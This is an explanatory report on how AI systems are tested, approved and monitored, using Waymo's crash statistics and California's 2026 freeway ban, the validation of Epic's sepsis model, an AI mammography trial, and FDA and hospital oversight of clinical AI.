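Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers and publishes the underlying data. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, including miles in Austin, Atlanta and the three areas above.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
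| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance. They had about 180, including crashes that were not their fault. The 95% figure is less precise because it is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

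These percentages depend on how researchers build the benchmark. They take four main steps:

1. They collect police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because both vehicles' miles are in the total.
3. They raise the human injury rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.
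4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary within a city.

The third step has a smaller effect than the choice of place. Without that step, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (68% of 3.77), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.56).

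Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes. In a separate analysis, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

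#### An independent check

Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed papers on which the method is based. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has changed little since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold.

Teoh and colleagues, who work outside Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and handled unreported crashes differently. Two of them are at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even small bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes reported by several companies. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these.

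IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared crashes that a reasonable person would report and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes qualify is subjective, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. But their injury result is very close to Waymo's, which came from a different method.

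### What the critics dispute

Some critics say the average driver is the wrong comparison for driverless vehicles. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, describes a report by researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans that compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers instead. The researchers found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. The newsletter replies that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means one crash out of three, removing it would lower the ratio to 1, so the result depends too heavily on one crash to support a conclusion either way.

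For injuries of any severity, even unusually careful drivers would need an injury rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo. Newer cars don't account for Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. Waymo collaborated on that insurance study.

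Philip Koopman points out that robotaxis often drive empty. If one is empty half the time and has one passenger the other half, it carries 0.5 people on average, while a taxi with the same passengers and a driver carries 1.5. He would therefore expect about a third as much harm to occupants even if both crashed equally often. Waymo answers that its figures include people outside the car, and that crashes with a deployed airbag fell by the same 82%. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, so this is a good answer for crashes in general, but empty trips still lower the injury figures.

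Liu also doubts the comparison because Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, which are slower than many roads people use. The benchmark leaves out freeways but still includes faster city roads. Liu would like independent researchers to run controlled tests, but says these researchers lack the raw data. Waymo disputes this and points to its downloadable crash and location files.

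Even if each trip is safer, cheap and pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more. At Waymo's rate, a robotaxi mile has 18% as many expected injury crashes as a human-driven mile. Total injury crashes would therefore rise only if robotaxis added more than about 4.6 miles of extra travel for every human-driven mile they replaced. Nobody can do this calculation for deaths yet.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

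The 3/n rule gives the smallest distance that could show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in a 2016 study. For the 95% upper bound to fall to that rate, a fleet needs:

n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, the distance would be 214 million miles.

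Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million, but they include deaths. Zipper reports that the company's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Each death increases the distance needed:

| Deaths | Miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

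Two deaths in 127 million miles are too few to compare Waymo's death rate with that of American drivers. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divides miles by deaths and gets a worse figure for Waymo (one death per 64 million miles) than for American drivers (one per 80 million or so). But an average fleet, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would have about a 40% chance of two or more deaths over the distance Waymo drove. The calculation also counts a death against Waymo whenever one of its cars is involved, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved.

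A fleet that has had some deaths needs more than 275 million miles to show parity with human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate were half the human rate, it would have about six deaths in 1.1 billion miles, and the upper bound on its rate would fall below the human rate only around that point. The company drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need about four more years. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

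Software updates complicate all of these counts. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that vehicle-safety researchers often group several versions together, because splitting the miles leaves too few for each version. About 35% of its mileage in its four oldest cities dates from the first half of 2026, so the record partly reflects recent software. But if the count restarted with every update, no version would drive far enough to be judged on deaths.

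The miles driven so far therefore support a claim about injuries on city streets, but not about deaths, or about freeways, which the analysis excludes.

### How California withdrew the freeways

Waymo's permission to drive became narrower in 2026 because of what happened on those freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo's cars drive into active construction zones, and it pauses freeway rides |
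| June | It recalls more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such entries |
| Later in the year | It resumes freeway rides |
| 1 October to 9 November | Its cars enter closed freeway lanes 11 more times |
| 11 November | California bars its driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | News of the bar comes out, and Waymo's pause covers freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

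*Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports the June recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn count from the company's filing. In one incident, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

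The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV pointed out that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the freeway ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and its service on city streets continues.

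Nobody was hurt in the 11 autumn incidents, so a regulator who watched only injury statistics would have had no reason to act. But 11 harmless entries are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If each had a 24% chance of injuring someone, 11 in a row without an injury would still happen about 5% of the time. An entry could injure someone because road workers stand in closed lanes and cars pass at high speed. The DMV treated each entry as evidence that the hazard was still there, much as a regulator using UL 4600's indicators would.

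Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. This makes sense if the fault is in software the whole fleet shares. The recall likewise covers all 4,488 of its cars.

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for software is usually an update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. For closed lanes, it had only a temporary measure, which was to keep the cars off freeways.

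An update can also fail to solve the problem. Federal investigators are examining whether a late 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations they are reviewing happened after it. The closed-lane incidents recurred after a recall. After a second failure of this kind, a regulator has good reason to ask for test results, not just a description of the fix, before restoring permission.

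As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix for closed lanes, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

### Who has to approve a driverless vehicle

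The company that makes a driverless car may need no approval, one or several, depending on where it operates.

| Rules | Who decides before driverless use | Main evidence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Compliance with standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigates defects and can order recalls |
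| California | The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the utilities commission for passenger service | Test record, safety plans and the company's certifications | The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle as self-driving, and licenses the operator if no one on board is in charge | Proof that it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
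| UN regulation on automated driving | A national approval authority in a country that applies it | An audit of the company's safety management, its safety case, and tests | The manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports to the authority |

US federal standards apply to the vehicle itself, and none tests how well software drives. A car with no steering wheel may need an exemption from them, but a robotaxi built from an ordinary car usually doesn't. States largely decide whether the software drives well enough, and some require much less than California. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates per mile.

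Britain's Act moves the decision to before deployment and makes a named company responsible for how the car drives. That company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services before then.

Under the UN regulation, whose text a UN working group settled in January 2026, the manufacturer's safety case serves as evidence, but the manufacturer doesn't make the final judgment. The authority audits how the company manages safety and checks its claims with tests on tracks and roads. This approach is closer to aviation's than the American rules are, though it sets no upper limit on the use of machine learning.

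The British and UN rules also set a different standard of comparison, a careful and competent human driver, whereas Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A company applying in Britain would need to estimate how often careful drivers crash. Waymo says it can't yet do this from public data, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

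## How is clinical AI tested, introduced and watched?

A hospital can introduce an AI system in stages, as Waymo does with its cars, and rely on it more as evidence accumulates. For a sepsis alert, the full sequence would have six steps:

1. In a retrospective test, developers run the model on old patient records and compare its warnings with what happened to the patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This can reveal problems that old records hide, such as blood results that reach the model an hour late.
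3. In a prospective study, staff use the alert and researchers measure what happens to patients, ideally against a randomly chosen group treated without it.
4. In local validation, each hospital that wants the alert checks it on its own patients.
5. Once the alert is in use, the hospital or the developer monitors it for signs that it is getting worse.
6. If it gets worse, someone corrects it or withdraws it.

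The first two steps measure how well the model predicts. Only the third can show whether patients do better, because an accurate warning doesn't help the patient if the nurse ignores it or the doctor has already started treatment.

### Which steps the law requires

Device law requires more of these steps in the higher classes, but rarely all of them.

| Legal status | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
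| US, not a device | Nothing from the FDA | Nothing from the FDA |
| US Class I | Usually no FDA review | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| US Class II | Usually a comparison with a product already on sale, with clinical data only in some cases | The same reports, plus any special controls |
| US Class III | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies | The same reports, plus any conditions of the approval |
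| EU Class IIa and IIb | A clinical evaluation, which a notified body assesses | A safety report at least every two years (IIa) or every year (IIb) |
| EU Class III | The same, and normally a clinical investigation | A safety report every year |

Most American AI devices take the Class II route. More than 96% of them reached the market by comparison with an earlier product, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7. Medical Device Network reports that developers have tested many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA notes are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. Many products have therefore had little testing beyond this first step when a hospital buys them.

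American device law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but it doesn't require them to validate the device on their own patients. In Europe, the AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and assign trained people to oversee them, once its duties for medical devices apply.

Many American hospitals voluntarily run some checks on their predictive models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that about 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias.

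### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Like some other alerts built into records software, it never went through FDA review, so no regulator had asked for an independent test.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published one. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, the results were:

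| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18%. About one alert in eight was correct.

Doctors learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the patients the system identified had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alerts might have sped up one patient's treatment for every 38 stays with an alert.

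#### Why Epic's figures were higher

Researchers often summarise a model like this by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers mostly disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, though hospitals bill differently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, even when they recognised it late. The Michigan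 team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

Results from one university hospital might not apply elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where a good alert could be especially useful, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

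A weak predictor can still help if staff use it well. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. For one group, Epic's score triggered a flag in the patient's record and an alert to a pharmacist, while the other group got ordinary care. The first group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the other group, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the score and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

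#### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital can train this version on data from its own past patients, so the formula is no longer the same everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version is also trained on a clinical definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had also worked on the 2021 study. To compare the sites fairly, the team set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

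| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied so much between hospitals that they can't copy each other's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its alert would go off less often and miss more patients. The alert burden is still high. Staff can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

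The 60% also excludes patients who had sepsis in their first hour, because the model can't score them reliably before a blood count is available. At Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases, so the alert gave advance warning in about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). No alert can give much warning about someone who arrives with sepsis, but a hospital that expects advance warning in 60% of all cases will get less than that.

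An alert already in use can also distort the measurement of its own accuracy. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, and so can look right partly because of the treatment it caused. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

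Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, even though the Michigan study had published bad results for it four years earlier.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The evidence for AI-supported mammography is much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas.

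| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers chose this measure because it includes the cancers that screening should have caught. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

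The higher detection rate is statistically significant, but it is less direct evidence of benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, while interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the other additional cancers found with AI would have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Even if there had still been 93 interval cancers, the detection rate would have risen to 78% because screening found more cancers. The evidence of benefit is strengthened by the fact that the detection rate improved for invasive cancers and not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless.

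AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (The headline is misleading, since the article describes the number of interval cancers as comparable.) The lighter workload helps a programme short of radiologists, even if AI only matches ordinary screening on cancers.

The comparison with the sepsis model is not entirely fair, because screening suits a trial. Every woman has the same examination and the diagnosis is fairly clear. Even so, the trial started in April 2021 and its main result did not appear until January 2026. A hospital that buys a different product, or a later version of the same one, can't assume it will get the same result, and neither can one that changes its equipment. In a Scottish evaluation of another mammography product, de Vries and colleagues (2023) found that new software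 on the X-ray machines changed how many women the AI flagged, although nobody had changed the AI.

### How many devices have clinical evidence, and how many get recalled

Few AI devices have had a trial of this kind. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published evidence on 521 FDA-authorised devices and found none for 226 (43%). Researchers had tested 144 on past patient data and 148 prospectively, but only 22 of those 148 in a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA evidence they never published, but hospitals can't use it to choose a product.

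Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI medical devices authorised up to November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

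Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled a similar share, 40 of 691 devices, mainly because of software problems. Reports to the FDA linked the devices to 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The FDA's public summaries mentioned data from a randomised trial for only six devices.

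These counts are hard to interpret. A recall may be a software correction that takes minutes, and it doesn't mean that anyone was hurt. A company that monitors its product well will find more faults and may recall it more often. A product with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have looked for faults. The missing validation suggests, but doesn't prove, that better studies would have prevented the recalls, since so many devices without a recall also lack published validation. The early timing is more informative, because testing before sale is supposed to catch faults that show up within months of ordinary use.

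### Change-control plans

A model that never changes will become outdated as patients, equipment and treatments change, but each update can introduce new faults. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) points out that the FDA's frameworks were built for devices that stay the same. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer must go back to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

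A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, lets the manufacturer make certain agreed changes later without a new submission. Covington traces the first plans to 2020, some years before Congress authorised them. A plan contains a description of the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

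A hypothetical program detects bleeding on head scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still detects at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy patients on a fixed test set. The company couldn't release a version under the plan that detects 95% of bleeds but clears only 84% of healthy patients, even if it thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

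A test set can become less reliable if the company uses it repeatedly. Suppose a retrained version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data.

A plan also works only for changes that the manufacturer controls. Many generative AI products send requests to a foundation model run by another company, which may change the model without notice. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and advance warning of changes. It also suggests rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The FDA is considering a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the model and commit to notifying customers of updates. However,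 developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

### Testing AI the way hospitals test doctors

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI sets out a testing method loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams, practise under supervision and remain subject to review, but they are not tested on every case they might meet. The equivalents for AI would be benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring, and the FDA would require more evidence where risk is higher on its two axes.

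#### Benchmarking the finished device

Manufacturers would benchmark the product as people will use it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that instructions to the model, safety filters and the user interface all affect performance, so a foundation model's exam scores are weak evidence of how well a medical product built on it will work.

Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks might cover. Three concern safety, such as whether the device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops. Four concern clinical skill, including adjusting drug doses for weight and kidney function. Two concern whether the device performs equally well with reworded questions, regional accents and different groups of patients. The last, which applies only to systems that carry out tasks, includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible step. A device would also lose marks for refusing too many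 reasonable questions.

One weakness of public benchmarks is that a foundation model's training text may include the questions and answers. The FDA therefore asks whether independent bodies could keep secret test sets. It would also consider letting a language model grade the answers, if that model is as independent of the manufacturer as a human expert would have to be.

#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

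The second stage checks the device in conditions closer to real care. Crowell & Moring and Innolitics describe five approaches, which the table applies to an imagined chatbot that advises people with chest pain.

| Approach | What the researchers do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on past patients' messages and compare its advice with their diagnoses | How patients would answer its questions |
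| Shadow deployment | Let it draft replies to current patients, without sending them | Whether patients would follow the advice |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors describe set symptoms to it | Symptoms that nobody wrote into the script |
| Clinician adjudication | Ask doctors to judge its output in real cases | Errors that the doctors would make too |
| Prospective study | Follow patients who use it | Harms too rare for a study of that size |

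A prospective study would not be compulsory for every device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for examples of when shadow evidence would be enough. The answer may depend on whether the device holds a conversation. Shadow deployment suits a sepsis alert, which reads the same data whether or not anyone sees its score. It suits a chatbot less well, because the patient answers the nurse's question, not the one the chatbot would have asked, so shadow deployment realistically tests only the chatbot's first message.

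The Chamber also objects to calling this an assessment of "competency", which suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as collecting the relevant facts or recognising when to send someone to hospital. Engineers likewise define assurance for one stated use at a time. Lenz regards the two stages as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and considers sample size the hard part.

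The FDA also has to decide how well a clinical AI must perform. It suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It asks whether the AI should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. By that standard, a chatbot that is worse than a cardiologist could pass in a district with no cardiologist. For tools that doctors use, the agency might evaluate the doctor and the AI together, which would capture alerts that doctors ignore as well as alerts that are wrong.

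### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most contested idea in the paper is that the FDA could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" and rely more on monitoring, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as considering. The manufacturer would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model.

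The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data, according to MedTech Dive.

#### The case for the trade

Innolitics, which is paid to help get such products cleared, argues that a study done months before launch tests one version of a device in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues after the device changes and reveals failures that nobody predicted.

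No affordable study before sale would rule out an error rate that matters when a chatbot has a million conversations a year. If the chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 3,000 test conversations, its developer can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations would contain any. That could still mean almost 1,000 dangerous replies a year. The Swedish trial took nearly five years, and a company might replace the foundation model in its product several times in that period.

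#### The case against

Monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. If the same chatbot does give dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, and clinicians review 500 a month, they will find the first case after two months on average. By then, about 167 patients will have received dangerous advice.

Reviewers also have to be able to recognise the error. A clinician can see that a dose is too high, but can't tell from a conversation that the patient had a heart attack the next day. To find that out, someone has to link the conversation to later hospital records. Some effects don't show up in monitoring at all. If a screening programme switched every clinic to AI and then counted interval cancers, it would have no group without AI for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether AI had caused a 12% change.

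It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive reports on more than 100 comments the FDA received when it asked earlier about monitoring AI devices. Hospitals wanted manufacturers to be responsible, and the American Hospital Association warned that some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". Another trade group thought that models that don't change by themselves might need no special monitoring. If manufacturers get the lighter review but nobody takes on the monitoring, patients will have neither the stricter review nor monitoring to protect them.

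Patients' representatives asked for monitoring to cover other harms as well as injuries. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed to extra visits, extra tests and distress when an AI output contradicts what people know about their own bodies. Ordinary incident reports rarely include these harms.

The trade makes most sense where an error does limited harm, shows up quickly and can be put right, as with advice on a mild rash. Treatment for a stroke meets none of these conditions, so the manufacturer should have the evidence before the first patient depends on the product. Regulators would also need to decide in advance which monitoring results would require a product's withdrawal. Epic's first sepsis model was outside the FDA's review, but it had no such rule and shows how long a weak product can stay in use when each customer must decide whether to stop using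 it.

### How hospitals monitor models and switch them off

Some hospital systems have built their own version of the six steps. Duke Health in North Carolina set up a committee that has overseen clinical algorithms since January 2021. *A Framework for the Oversight and Local Deployment of Safe and High-Quality Prediction Models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes the committee, which was managing 52 models at the time.

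Duke grades each tool partly by where it came from. A published score that doctors already use widely gets a light review, while a model derived from data goes through four phases: development, silent evaluation (a shadow deployment), a limited trial of effectiveness, and general use. The team responsible must satisfy the committee before the model moves to the next phase. After release, the team keeps reporting on the model's performance, and the committee can require changes or retire it.

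This grading measures how much is unknown about a tool, not how critical it is. A well-established score can guide life-and-death decisions, while a new model may only predict who will miss an appointment. A hospital needs to grade tools on both, much as EASA grades an aircraft system by the consequences of failure and separately by its authority.

#### Signs that show up quickly

A hospital has to act before it is certain about missed cases. If a small hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and its alert normally catches 60% of them, chance alone will often move the monthly figure by 11 percentage points either way, so a real fall to 50% could go unnoticed for months.

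The number of alerts is much easier to watch, because nobody has to work out who really had sepsis. When covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, Wong and colleagues (2021) counted Epic's sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. In a hospital with 400 patients, that is a rise from 36 to 84 patients a day. Ordinary variation would rarely take the count above about 53, so one day's count would be enough to show that something had changed.

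The AI committee at Michigan's hospital decided to switch the model off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised too many false alerts. The committee could act quickly because someone was monitoring the model and had the authority to switch it off. The hospital was using the model again by late 2024, when it moved to version 2.

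#### Working without the model

Federal privacy and security rules (HIPAA) require Duke, like every American hospital with electronic records, to have a plan for operating when its records system fails. Hospitals are also expected to consider which applications are most critical. These plans usually cover the loss of the whole records system, so a hospital needs a separate procedure for when it switches off an alert that was wrong.

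For sepsis, the procedure could be simple. The person who switches off the alert tells every ward, so that staff don't take a lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well. Nurses then check patients more often and use a paper score such as Britain's NEWS2, which adds up points for breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Wong and colleagues write that Epic's new model outperforms simple clinical scores, so the ward should expect to miss more patients with sepsis while the alert is off, and may need extra staff. Nurses also have to practise the procedure, since people who rely on a tool may stop looking for the signs themselves.

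Hospitals can also keep an older model running in the background. The four health systems did this for research with the first version of Epic's model after they introduced the second. A hospital could switch back to the older model if an update went wrong, but not during a network failure, which would stop both versions.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently before the four health systems chose one. The health systems could not do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off for long enough.

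## Should safety work on the most critical systems come first?

Regulators, research funders and companies have limited money and too few specialists, so they have to decide which AI systems get safety work first. If they go by assurance levels, they start with the systems whose failure does the most harm. Good arguments support that order, but it leaves out how many people use a system, how often it fails, and how much an improvement costs.

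### The case for starting with critical systems

Some failures do harm that nobody can undo. Correcting the model after a car fails to brake doesn't help the person it hit, so the safety work has to come before the failure. If a shopping site recommends the wrong shoes, however, the customer can return them and the developer can correct the model afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to deployment. They want decision-makers to ask how much harm a wrong decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it.

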